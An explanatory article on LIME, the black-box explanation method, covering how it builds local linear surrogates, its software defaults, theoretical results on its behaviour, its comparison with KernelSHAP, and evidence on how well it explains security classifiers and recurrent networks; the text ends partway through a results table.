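# LIME as a Black-Box Explanation Method: How Well It Explains Security Classifiers and Recurrent Networks

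## The question about LIME that was left open in 2018

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tried it on text and image classifiers. Security classifiers sort files, programs and network traffic into harmless and harmful, and the analysts who act on their alarms also want reasons for them. In 2018, the inventors of a rival method, LEMNA, wrote that it was still uncertain whether LIME could provide good ones.

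### Explaining one prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs agree with the labels on a large collection of examples. A PDF classifier might take 135 numbers that describe a file, such as how many fonts and JavaScript markers it contains, and return the probability that the file is malicious. Each of those numbers is a feature. For other classifiers, the features are words, pixels or bytes.

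A large neural network can contain millions of neurons, and nobody can tell from them why it produced a given output. Most explanation methods rank the features instead. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) considers a network f that makes the prediction f(x) = y for an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ). It defines an explanation as a vector r = (r₁, …, rₙ), where rᵢ expresses how relevant xᵢ was to that prediction. A positive value counts towards the prediction and a negative value against it. Warnecke and colleagues assume that an expert will typically look at the ten features with the highest values.

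In the standard illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for it and "no fatigue" as evidence against. A doctor can compare this short list with what doctors know about flu and decide whether to trust the prediction. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), give a similar example from network security. In a port scan, an attacker tries one connection after another to find out which services a machine offers. If a detector flags a port scan, an analyst would hope to see a high number of connections, their short duration and a low rate of successful logins at the top of the ranking.

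Such a ranking is local: it concerns one input. A feature that matters across the whole dataset may have played no part in this prediction, and vice versa. The ranking also describes the model rather than the world. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on it would score well in testing but be useless in a clinic. A faithful explanation would rank the ID number near the top, which looks absurd but is what the designer needs to know. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in another *SoK*, distinguish this use, checking a model before deployment, from the analyst's use, deciding what to do about an alert. They also count attackers among the interested parties, since an explanation can expose a model's weak points.

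### Black-box and white-box explanations

Explanation methods differ in how much access they need. A black-box explanation uses only inputs and outputs: someone sends the model many inputs, records the scores that come back, and works out from these which features matter. A white-box explanation uses the model's internals. The simplest white-box method computes the gradient, rᵢ = ∂y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes, and computing it directly requires the network's parameters. (Nadeem and colleagues use "white-box" differently, for models simple enough to understand without help, such as decision trees.)

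Black-box methods don't need access to a model's internals, but they have to approximate a function that a white-box method can work on directly. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, thought this trade-off worthwhile in security because people often use pre-trained models whose architecture, parameters or training data are not all available. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, likewise call white-box access impractical for proprietary or obfuscated models. Warnecke and colleagues agree in the case of a learning service that someone audits remotely, but they observe that a stand-alone malware detector usually computes its predictions and explanations within the same system, where the network is accessible. When the parameters are available, LIME has to compete with methods that can use more information.

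### The networks that security uses

Warnecke and colleagues name three types of neural network as prevalent in security.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest architecture. It consists of layers of neurons, each of which takes in the outputs of the whole previous layer. The design has no built-in assumption about which features belong next to each other, so it suits lists of unrelated measurements. One MLP in the study detects Android malware from features such as the permissions an app requests and the network addresses in its code.

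In a convolutional network (CNN), a neuron takes input only from a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, and the neighbourhoods overlap. This makes the network good at finding local patterns wherever they occur, which is why CNNs became the usual choice for images. Security researchers have used them to find malicious patterns directly in the bytecode instructions of Android apps, rather than in a summary of those instructions.

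A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one step at a time. Some of its neurons form loops, so earlier inputs affect how it handles later ones. LSTM and GRU networks are the common forms. A compiled program is a long sequence of bytes, and an analyst who wants to reverse engineer it must first find where each function begins and ends. Shin, Song and Moazzezi applied RNNs to this problem in *Recognizing Functions in Binaries with Neural Networks* (2015). Their networks halved the error rate of the best earlier machine-learning method on six of eight benchmarks and roughly matched it on the other two. Other researchers have used an RNN to find vulnerabilities in source code.

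Guo and colleagues argued in 2018 that security relied mainly on RNNs and MLPs and that CNNs were not very popular there, because code and file metadata lack the grid structure of an image. That may have been too sweeping even then, and the field has since changed. Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, describe a line of CNN malware detectors that work on raw bytes, beginning with MalConv. Their own detector is a transformer, which uses an operation called attention to relate the positions in a sequence to one another. It reached 98.35% accuracy, against 95.71% and 97.98% for two CNNs. In vulnerability detection, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic literature Review for Transformer-based Software Vulnerability detection*, found 80 transformer studies from 2021 to 2025. The doubt about RNNs therefore concerns an architecture that newer security work has partly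 moved away from, but the doubt about security data is still relevant.

### LIME and its role as a comparison method

LIME is a black-box method. It divides the input into interpretable components, such as words or image patches, switches some of them off at random, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple linear model, called a surrogate, to these results. The surrogate approximates the classifier only near that input, and its coefficients give the ranking of the components.

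That recipe doesn't use the classifier's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a method that would also work on classifiers nobody had built yet. Anyone who can get class probabilities from a model can run LIME on it. The code is also public, and in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction for general readers, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) produce an explanation with one line of Python. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method and its many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) report that 21,343 papers had cited the original as of January 2025.

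All this makes LIME the natural method to compare new explanation methods against. It runs on whatever model the researchers have chosen, and reviewers know it. But these experiments are less useful for learning about LIME itself, because many of the people who run them are proposing another method and choose LIME's settings themselves.

### What Guo and colleagues doubted

Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA as a black-box explanation method for security. They compared it with LIME, which they called the state of the art among black-box methods, and with a procedure that selects features at random. They wrote that researchers had used LIME to explain image classifiers and language applications, but that its performance on security applications and RNNs was "not yet clear". This was a fair description of the published evidence. Elsewhere in the paper they claimed more firmly, based partly on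 their own experiments, that methods like LIME do not support RNNs well. "Support" must mean "explain accurately" here, since LIME runs on an RNN as readily as on any other model.

One of their reasons is that features can depend on each other. A linear surrogate gives each feature a fixed weight and adds the weights up, but an RNN may base its decision on features occurring together. Their example is a product review containing the phrase "not worth the price". The word "not" has no fixed sentiment ("not bad" is mild praise), so a method that scores words individually may highlight "not" and miss the phrase that determined the prediction.

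Suppose a detector outputs 1 if bytes A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. A linear model fitted with equal weight to the four possible combinations gives each byte a coefficient of 0.5, with a constant of −0.25. It predicts 0.75 where the detector outputs 1, and 0.25 where only one byte is present and the detector outputs 0. The surrogate is wrong on all four combinations, and it cannot express that each byte has no effect without the other. Yet it still ranks A and B equally, and above any byte that has no effect. This kind of dependence certainly makes the surrogate's numbers inaccurate, but only experiments can show how much it distorts the ranking, which is what an analyst sees.

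Guo and colleagues also doubted that the decision boundary, the surface in feature space where the classifier switches from one class to another, is straight enough near the input. If it curves sharply, the perturbed samples, which are copies of the input with some components switched off, easily land outside the region where a straight line fits well, and the fitted line then has the wrong slope. LIME's inventors had already warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbed samples and showing the user the result.

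Both objections also apply outside security. Words in a sentence depend on each other, as the product review example shows, and Guo and colleagues say that most complex networks have locally non-linear boundaries, which would include the image networks on which LIME had already produced sensible-looking results. The argument specific to security is that mistakes in an explanation do more harm there. When an explanation of the label "orange" highlights a patch with ragged edges, a person looking at the picture can still see that the model responded to the orange. Errors are harder to spot in code. In the machine code that Guo and colleagues studied, the byte c3 is a return instruction, which usually ends a function, and the byte 90 is an instruction that does nothing, which compilers insert as padding. An explanation that marks one when the network relied on the other gives the analyst a false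 rule about how the detector works, with no visible sign of the mistake.

Warnecke and colleagues extend this argument by pointing out that a person can take in a whole image at once but cannot inspect a large set of non-graphic features, so an explanation in security has to be short as well as accurate. They add that an attacker may deliberately submit inputs on which the explanation method fails. In 2026, Shreekumar and colleagues similarly argued that explanations of images may cover broad regions and tolerate small variations, while security often requires concise and consistent evidence about particular features. If they are right, LIME could be as accurate on malware as on photographs and still not be good enough.

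### Two questions in one sentence

Security applications and RNNs are separate matters, though they are mentioned together in the 2018 remark. The function-start detector in the LEMNA experiments involves both, since it is a recurrent network that works on machine code. The other system in those experiments, a PDF classifier, is an MLP, so its results are not evidence for or against LIME on recurrent networks. An LSTM that classifies film reviews is recurrent but has nothing to do with security.

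The reasons for doubt can be divided in a similar way. Dependence between features is mainly a concern for sequences. Guo and colleagues describe the PDF features as relatively independent and the bytes of a program as highly dependent. The consequences of a wrong highlight are a concern for security, whatever the network. A curved decision boundary could cause trouble in any of these cases. So if LIME does badly on PDF files, recurrence cannot be the cause, and a good result on film reviews would not show whether LIME works on machine code.

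"Security data" covers inputs of very different sizes. The PDF classifier takes 135 features, the function detector takes sequences of at most 200 bytes, and the RNN for vulnerable source code takes 50 tokens. Some Android apps contain more than half a million instructions. Learning by switching components off is a very different task at each of these sizes, regardless of what the data are about.

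Warnecke and colleagues knew of only one explanation technique, LEMNA, that anyone had investigated in security. They compared six methods, including LIME, on four security systems that use MLPs, a CNN and an RNN. Bhusal and colleagues ran LIME and other methods on system logs, malware and adversarial images (images altered to fool a classifier). The wider field grew quickly. Nadeem and colleagues report that a Google Scholar search for articles on explainability, learning and cybersecurity returned 42 for 2015 and more than 2,600 for 2021. In 2026, Shreekumar and colleagues still used LIME as a comparison method, on five security tasks ranging from phishing websites to network attacks.

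## How LIME builds an explanation

LIME switches components of the input off and fits a linear surrogate. The user must make several choices, including what counts as a component and how close a perturbed sample must be to the original, and these can change the explanation considerably.

### The steps

LIME first needs a set of interpretable components. Ribeiro and colleagues use the distinct words of a text, or the superpixels of an image, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. The classifier may use a different input format, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). Here x is the input in the classifier's format, and x′ is the same input written as a list with a 1 for each component.

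LIME then randomly chooses how many components to keep and which ones, and deletes the other words or greys out the other superpixels. Each perturbed sample is represented as z′, a list of ones and zeros, and as z, in the classifier's format. In *LIME*, a blog post from April 2016, Ribeiro gives the example "I hate this movie", which yields copies such as "I hate movie" and "I this movie". Few people would write these sentences, but the classifier still scores them. The score, f(z), is the probability of the class being explained. If there are several classes, LIME explains each one separately.

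Each perturbed sample also gets a proximity weight:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance between the original and the copy, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance and so how local the explanation is. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and straight-line distance for images. An identical copy has weight 1, a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ has weight 0.02.

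Next, LIME selects K components with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A strong penalty forces every coefficient to zero. As the penalty weakens, components enter the model, and LIME keeps K of them. Lasso also shrinks the coefficients it retains, so LIME refits the K components by weighted least squares without the penalty.

The final coefficients are the explanation, and each one estimates how much its component adds to the score when present. In Ribeiro's blog post, a classifier gives a newsgroup message a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. The surrogate therefore predicts 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31 for the message without them, and Ribeiro reports that the classifier's output drops to about that value. Checking a LIME explanation this way takes one extra query.

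### The general objective

Ribeiro and colleagues present these steps as one case of a more general problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The explanation ξ(x) is the simple model g, out of a family G, that makes the sum in brackets smallest. The loss L measures how badly g imitates the classifier f near x. The term Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, for instance the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model. For linear surrogates, g(z′) = w · z′, where w is the list of coefficients (in practice there is also a constant, the intercept), and the loss is

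L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

with the sum running over all perturbed samples. The complexity term is a hard limit: Ω(g) is zero for up to K non-zero coefficients and infinite beyond that. Finding the best K components exactly is intractable, so Lasso serves as an approximation.

LIME's general formula does not require a linear surrogate. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the surrogate is the part that researchers have most often tried to replace. LEMNA, for example, uses a mixture of linear models instead.

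### The published algorithm and the public package

Anyone who installs the public LIME package gets something slightly different from the algorithm in the paper. Its default solver is ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, and Lasso is only an option. If the user asks for six components or fewer, the package adds them one at a time. Otherwise it fits all the components together and keeps those with the largest weights. The default for text and tables is ten, so a default run never uses Lasso. The documentation lists these other defaults:

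| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Most components shown | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |

Ribeiro and colleagues drew 15,000 samples in their own experiments with text classifiers, three times the package's default.

The widths for text and images are closer than they look. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) explains that the text code multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so a width of 25 is equivalent to 0.25 on the original distance. The paper gives the kernel in the code as exp(−D²/2ν²), where ν is the width. DIANNA, another explanation package, has the same kernel in its *Source code for lime_timeseries*, written as the square root of exp(−D²/ν²). A width of ν in the software therefore corresponds to σ =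 √2 ν in the LIME paper's formula, and copying a value from one to the other changes the neighbourhood.

With these defaults, a text that keeps half of its distinct words has weight 0.50, and one that keeps a tenth of them has weight 0.02. On tables, LIME with default settings is barely local. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the package handles them. It splits each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, and the interpretable component is "this column is in the same bin as the input". For each perturbed sample, LIME picks a bin at random in every column and draws a value from within it. The squared distance is the number of columns whose bin has changed. Because the default width grows with the square root of the number of columns, a sample in which every column has changed still has weight exp(−1/(2 × 0.75²)),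 or about 0.41. (Garreau and von Luxburg write the default width as √(0.75d) for d columns, which would make the weight 0.51.)

By default, LIME's text version removes all occurrences of a word together. It can instead treat each position separately and replace removed words with a placeholder, which the documentation recommends only for classifiers that use word order. Recurrent networks normally do, so a fair test on one should use this option or something like it. For numerical sequences, the package has an explainer that flattens each sequence into a table row with one column per feature per time step, so a sequence of 50 steps with ten features becomes a row with 500 columns.

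### A worked example: "not bad"

Suppose a sentiment model gives "not bad" a score of 0.8, "not" alone 0.3, "bad" alone 0.1, and the empty text 0.5. These are the only possible combinations, so LIME can test all of them.

With equal weights, the coefficient of "not" is the average score with the word minus the average score without it: (0.8 + 0.3)/2 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.05 for "bad", and the intercept is 0.275. If the original text instead has a weight of 1, each one-word text 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the coefficients become 0.52 for "not" and 0.32 for "bad", and the intercept becomes −0.1.

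| Text | Model's score | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, local weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 | 0.575 | 0.74 |
| not | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.42 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.22 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.275 | −0.10 |

Neither surrogate reproduces the scores, because no linear surrogate can. A linear surrogate's predictions for "not bad" and the empty text must have the same sum as its predictions for the two single words, but the model's scores sum to 1.3 and 0.4. The difference, 0.9, is the interaction between the words, and an exact formula for the model needs a separate term for it. That formula starts at 0.5, subtracts 0.2 if "not" is present and 0.4 if "bad" is present, and adds 0.9 if both are. Each word on its own lowers the score, yet both fits give both words positive coefficients. These coefficients reasonably describe what each word contributes when the other is present, but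 they don't show that the contribution depends on the other word.

The weights also change the explanation. In the first fit "not" matters five times as much as "bad", and in the second only 1.6 times as much. If the weight of the empty text falls to 0.0003, the package's value, and each text still counts once, the coefficients approach 0.70 and 0.50, which are the drops in the score from deleting each word alone from the original. With a narrow kernel, LIME thus tests single deletions, and with a wide one it averages each word's effect over many contexts, both of which are worth knowing about a model.

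R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces, is about 0.24 for the first fit and, with the weights included, about 0.72 for the second. The model and its interaction are the same in both cases. The second fit looks better because its worst error, on the empty text, gets very little weight. A high R² is therefore weak evidence of fidelity unless you also know the kernel width.

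### What switching components off cannot show

LIME perturbs a text only by removing words. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the perturbed samples therefore contain no words that weren't in the original document. If a classifier labels a message harmless because it lacks the word "password", no LIME explanation of that message can include "password". The tabular version is less restricted because a column that records an absence still has a value, which LIME can change. Whether an explanation can include a missing Android permission therefore depends on how the researcher encodes the app.

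LIME never reorders words. A model that distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" relies on order, but a coefficient for each word, or even for each position, can show only that the words matter. In a recurrent network, deleting a word also moves every later word one step earlier. Some of the change in the score may come from this shift, which is one reason to replace words with placeholders instead of deleting them. Another way to respect order is to sample whole substrings, as one later variant for recurrent networks does.

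LIME also cannot explain predictions that depend on a property of the whole input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Every superpixel is sepia, so no list of present and absent superpixels explains the label. A malware detector that responded to file length would pose the same problem if the components were bytes.

Finally, the perturbed samples can be unlike the data the classifier normally handles. Tabular LIME samples each column independently, so it ignores correlations between columns. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested this on 250 predictions about Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from census records. An anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of LIME's samples, compared with 10.1% of held-out real records. Replacing LIME's samples with ones drawn jointly across the columns reduced the flagged share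 to 4.2% and changed the top-ranked feature in 90% of cases, even though the classifier and inputs stayed the same. The broken correlations may not be the whole reason, because the two sampling schemes also differ in scale and construction.

### Noise from random sampling

A text with 30 distinct words has about a billion possible subsets of those words, and LIME samples 5,000 of them. Another run samples different subsets and returns somewhat different coefficients.

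If the classifier were exactly linear in the components, any sufficiently varied set of samples would give the same coefficients. They vary between runs because the surrogate does not fit the classifier exactly. In the equal-weight version of "not bad", the surrogate misses every score by 0.225. If LIME drew the four texts at random N times, the standard error of each coefficient would be about 0.45/√N, which is 0.006 for 5,000 samples and 0.045 for 100. The coefficient of "bad" is only 0.05, so with 100 samples it would come out negative in roughly one run in eight.

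An explanation is harder to estimate when the input has more components. The same samples have to determine more coefficients, the surrogate can leave out more interactions, and each component often has a smaller effect. If there are fewer samples than components, least squares has no unique solution, and the ranking depends partly on the penalty or the selection rule. A narrow kernel has a similar effect, because only a few samples carry much weight. Weighting samples by proximity reduces the noise from distant samples, which is why Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but it also leaves less data to estimate from.

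The usual test of LIME's stability is to run it repeatedly on the same input and compare the rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency as the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs, with everything fixed except the random samples. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and measured agreement on the top ten superpixels with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for complete agreement. LIME averaged 0.889, ahead of two variants at 0.852 and 0.723. So LIME can be fairly stable, at least on images, where a superpixel groups many pixels into one component. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how much LIME varies from one random seed to the next and uses that variation as a noise floor when it compares explanations. A comparison of LIME with another method needs a similar baseline,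 because otherwise a single unlucky run could decide the result.

Extra samples reduce this noise but don't correct a surrogate that is wrong for other reasons. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) increased LIME's samples from a few hundred to 100,000. On Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal-risk records, the error was no lower with 100,000 samples than with 500. On all four benchmarks, two alternative methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000. The paper attributes the gap to LIME violating a constraint on the explanation that the paper's own methods satisfy. Getting the same answer from LIME on every run therefore shows that the explanation is stable, but not that it accurately reflects the model.

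### What mathematicians have proved

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the first theoretical study of LIME, analysed a simplified tabular version on linear models, where the right answer is known. It proved that with enough samples, LIME's coefficients settle at values proportional to the model's partial derivatives, and features that the model ignores get zero. In one experiment, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, and eight other features had no effect. LIME gave about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and roughly zero for the rest. It found the right features and signs, but made two equally important features look unequal.

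That result used a kernel width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero, though the model had not changed. Garreau and von Luxburg also showed that the surrogate's prediction at the input being explained is generally wrong, even when the model being explained is linear.

Their second paper covers the package's default tabular version, apart from the small ridge penalty and feature selection, and holds for any bounded model. For a wide kernel and p bins per column, the coefficient of column j approaches

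βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × ( E[f(z) | column j is in the input's bin] − E[f(z)] )

where E is an average over the perturbed samples. In plain terms, LIME reports how much higher the model's output is, on average, when the column has roughly the value it has in this input. Since the default width is large, this is close to what users get. It is a sensible quantity, but the average runs over samples from the whole range of the training data, and a security analyst who expects a description of the model near one suspicious file may not realise this.

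Two inputs that fall into the same bin in every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The explanation is therefore stable within the box formed by those bins but can change abruptly at its edge. If the model's output varies within the box, the explanation cannot match it throughout.

The number of bins can greatly change LIME's coefficients. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the model's own coefficient times a factor that compares the average value in the input's bin with the averages in the other bins. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and its value in this input is 1. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, the input is in the third bin, and the factor is 10/3. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input is now in the middle bin, so the differences cancel and the factor is zero, however strongly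 the model depends on the feature. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this in an experiment with ten features, where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

The kernel width has no effect on the coefficients when the default version of LIME explains a linear model, but it does affect them for other models. For a non-linear model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found a coefficient that changed sign as the width varied. *Regional Explanations* (2026) likewise reports that a slight change in width could substantially alter the coefficients for a random forest. Because of this sensitivity, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels, and they consider the package's default satisfactory. However, explanations lose locality when the kernel is wide.

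Mardaoui and Garreau extended the analysis to text. They proved that the coefficients again converge, but the number of samples needed to guarantee this grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. For a review with 35 distinct words, that factor alone is nearly 80 trillion. This bound is far too pessimistic, since 5,000 samples brought the coefficients close to the predicted values in their experiments, but it means there is no useful theoretical guarantee for long inputs. They also found that the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose the width.

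Mardaoui and Garreau's result on simple decision trees bears on the doubt that Guo and colleagues raised about dependent features. They proved that if a model outputs 1 only when p particular words are all present, LIME gives those words larger coefficients than all the others. This ranking is correct, as it was for the detector that needed bytes A and B. For a long text and a wide kernel, their formulas put the gap between the coefficients of a required word and an irrelevant one at about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)), which is 0.5 for two required words, 0.14 for five and 0.05 for ten. Random sampling rarely leaves ten particular words in place together, so few samples make the model output 1. For a detector that needs many bytes or instructions at once, the gap would therefore be small, and sampling noise could easily hide it.

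These results do not extend directly to recurrent networks, because Mardaoui and Garreau assume a classifier whose input contains no information about word order. The input is a score for each word, based on how often the word occurs in a document and how rare it is elsewhere.

### How KernelSHAP changes the weights

KernelSHAP keeps LIME's linear surrogate but replaces its proximity weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's kernel and penalty are chosen heuristically. They proposed choosing both so that the surrogate's coefficients equal Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff among players. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that component is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the components.

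In "not bad", adding "not" first changes the score from 0.5 to 0.3, and adding it second changes the score from 0.1 to 0.8. The average of these changes, −0.2 and 0.7, is 0.25. The average for "bad" is 0.05. These coefficients are the same as in the equal-weight fit, which is always true with two components but not in general with more. The intercept is now 0.5, the score of the empty text, and 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.05 gives exactly 0.8, the score of "not bad".

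Lundberg and Lee proved that weighted regression produces these values if there is no complexity penalty and each perturbed sample has the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / ( C(M, k) × k × (M − k) )

where M is the number of components, k is how many of them are on, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k out of M. For a text of ten distinct words, the weights compare as follows:

| Words kept | LIME's text default | KernelSHAP |
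|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | infinite |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |

Only the proportions within each column matter. LIME's weights fall steadily as words are removed, and *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) notes that LIME gives almost no weight to samples with few words. KernelSHAP's weights are high for samples with very few or nearly all of the words, because a sample with one word shows what that word does alone, and a sample with nine shows what happens without the tenth. Its infinite weights require the surrogate to match the model exactly on the full and empty inputs. An implementation can build both conditions into the fit or draw samples in proportion to the weights. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that drawing a sample more often is equivalent to weighting it more heavily,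 so LIME's effective weights depend on its sampling scheme as well as its kernel.

Lundberg and Lee use the term local accuracy for a surrogate that matches the model exactly at the full input. A second property, missingness, gives no credit to components that the input lacks, and LIME has this property. The third, consistency, requires that a component's coefficient not fall if the model changes so that the component contributes at least as much as before in every context. They proved that Shapley values are the only coefficients in an additive explanation with all three properties, so LIME must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The locally weighted fit of "not bad" violates local accuracy because the surrogate gives 0.74 where the model gives 0.8.

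These properties concern how a method divides the score, and KernelSHAP still has only one coefficient per component. It splits the interaction of 0.9 equally between "not" and "bad". Its surrogate predicts 0.75 for "not" alone and 0.55 for "bad" alone, while the model gives 0.3 and 0.1. Its errors on those two texts are larger than those of either LIME fit.

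## Text and image classifiers, where LIME was first tested

People who work with text and images adopted LIME widely, even though its surrogate leaves out word order and interactions. LIME suits their data because words and image patches mean something to a reader, whatever numbers the classifier computes from them. A person can also still judge the input after LIME removes a component, which nobody can do with a program that has lost forty of its bytes. For example, "I hate movie" is still a negative review, so a reader can tell whether the classifier's new score makes sense.

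A rough highlight is often enough for a person to make sense of an image classifier's prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on Inception, Google's image network, with a photograph that contains an acoustic guitar. The network's top prediction was "electric guitar", with probability 0.32, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Acoustic and electric guitars both have fretboards, so this rough highlight makes the mistake look reasonable. But it is weak evidence that LIME's explanation is faithful to the network, because a patch on the guitar would look right to a person even if the network had relied on something else.

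### The 2016 experiments

To measure fidelity properly, you need to know which features the model actually uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two simple kinds of classifier, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. Both used a bag of words, which records the words in a text but ignores their order. The researchers limited each model to at most ten words for any one review, had each explanation method pick ten words, and counted how many of the words the model used were among them.

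LIME found more than 90% of the important words on average, for both models and both datasets. A greedy procedure, which removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction flips, did badly on the decision trees because changing a single word often has no effect on their predictions. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only in combination. This result favours LIME when features depend on each other, and it agrees with what Mardaoui and Garreau later proved about simple trees.

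But the test was easy because neither model could use word order and a list of ten words had room for every correct answer. The result is weak evidence of how well LIME explains a network that reads 200 bytes in sequence.

Two further experiments used simulated users. In the first, the researchers declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and tested whether a user could tell from the explanation which predictions depended on them. LIME did best on all four classifiers, including a random forest that used averaged word embeddings. In the second, the user chose between two random forests with nearly equal validation accuracy. Their test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points because ten artificial features stopped being informative in the test data. Over 800 runs, LIME's explanations led to the better forest more often than the greedy ones.

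The first experiments with real people used a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It had learned to rely on words in message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words by hand, trained a second version, and tested both versions on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

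| | Newsgroup test set | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who looked only at the test set would deploy the wrong classifier. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, saw six-word explanations from both classifiers for six messages and were good at picking the cleaned version. They did well with both LIME and the greedy procedure, though better with LIME, so some of the benefit came simply from seeing influential words. Choosing the six messages so that their explanations covered many different words also helped a lot.

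In a follow-up, workers crossed out words that they thought should not matter, and the researchers retrained the original classifier without those words. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the classifier did much better on the web pages. The workers did not need to know any machine learning.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in front of snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and asked whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked. Then they showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations and asked again. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

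This is a large change, but no comparison group looked twice without explanations, and some students might have thought of the snow on a second look. Any viewer could also recognise this flaw once it was highlighted, whereas flaws in a malware detector are rarely so easy to see.

None of the classifiers in these measurements was recurrent. Ribeiro and colleagues included LSTMs in a demonstration of LIME at a language-processing conference that year, where visitors could try it on classifiers for politeness, sentiment and newsgroup topics, but the paper on the demonstration reports no measurements. Deep networks in general received little testing. The husky classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception, and Inception's own predictions were explained in only one illustrated example.

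### Neural text classifiers

Later comparisons filled part of this gap. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested LIME and several other methods on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, judging the sentiment of tweets, and judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Their models included a CNN, the transformer BERT, and an LSTM, which belongs with the recurrent networks discussed later. They gave each method an overall score from 0 to 1 by averaging its scores on five properties. These included faithfulness, based on how fast the model's performance falls as the top-ranked words are masked, agreement with the words that people had marked as important, and consistency between similar inputs.

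| | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, LIME | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| CNN, best gradient method | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| CNN, random scores | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| BERT, best gradient method | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| BERT, random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

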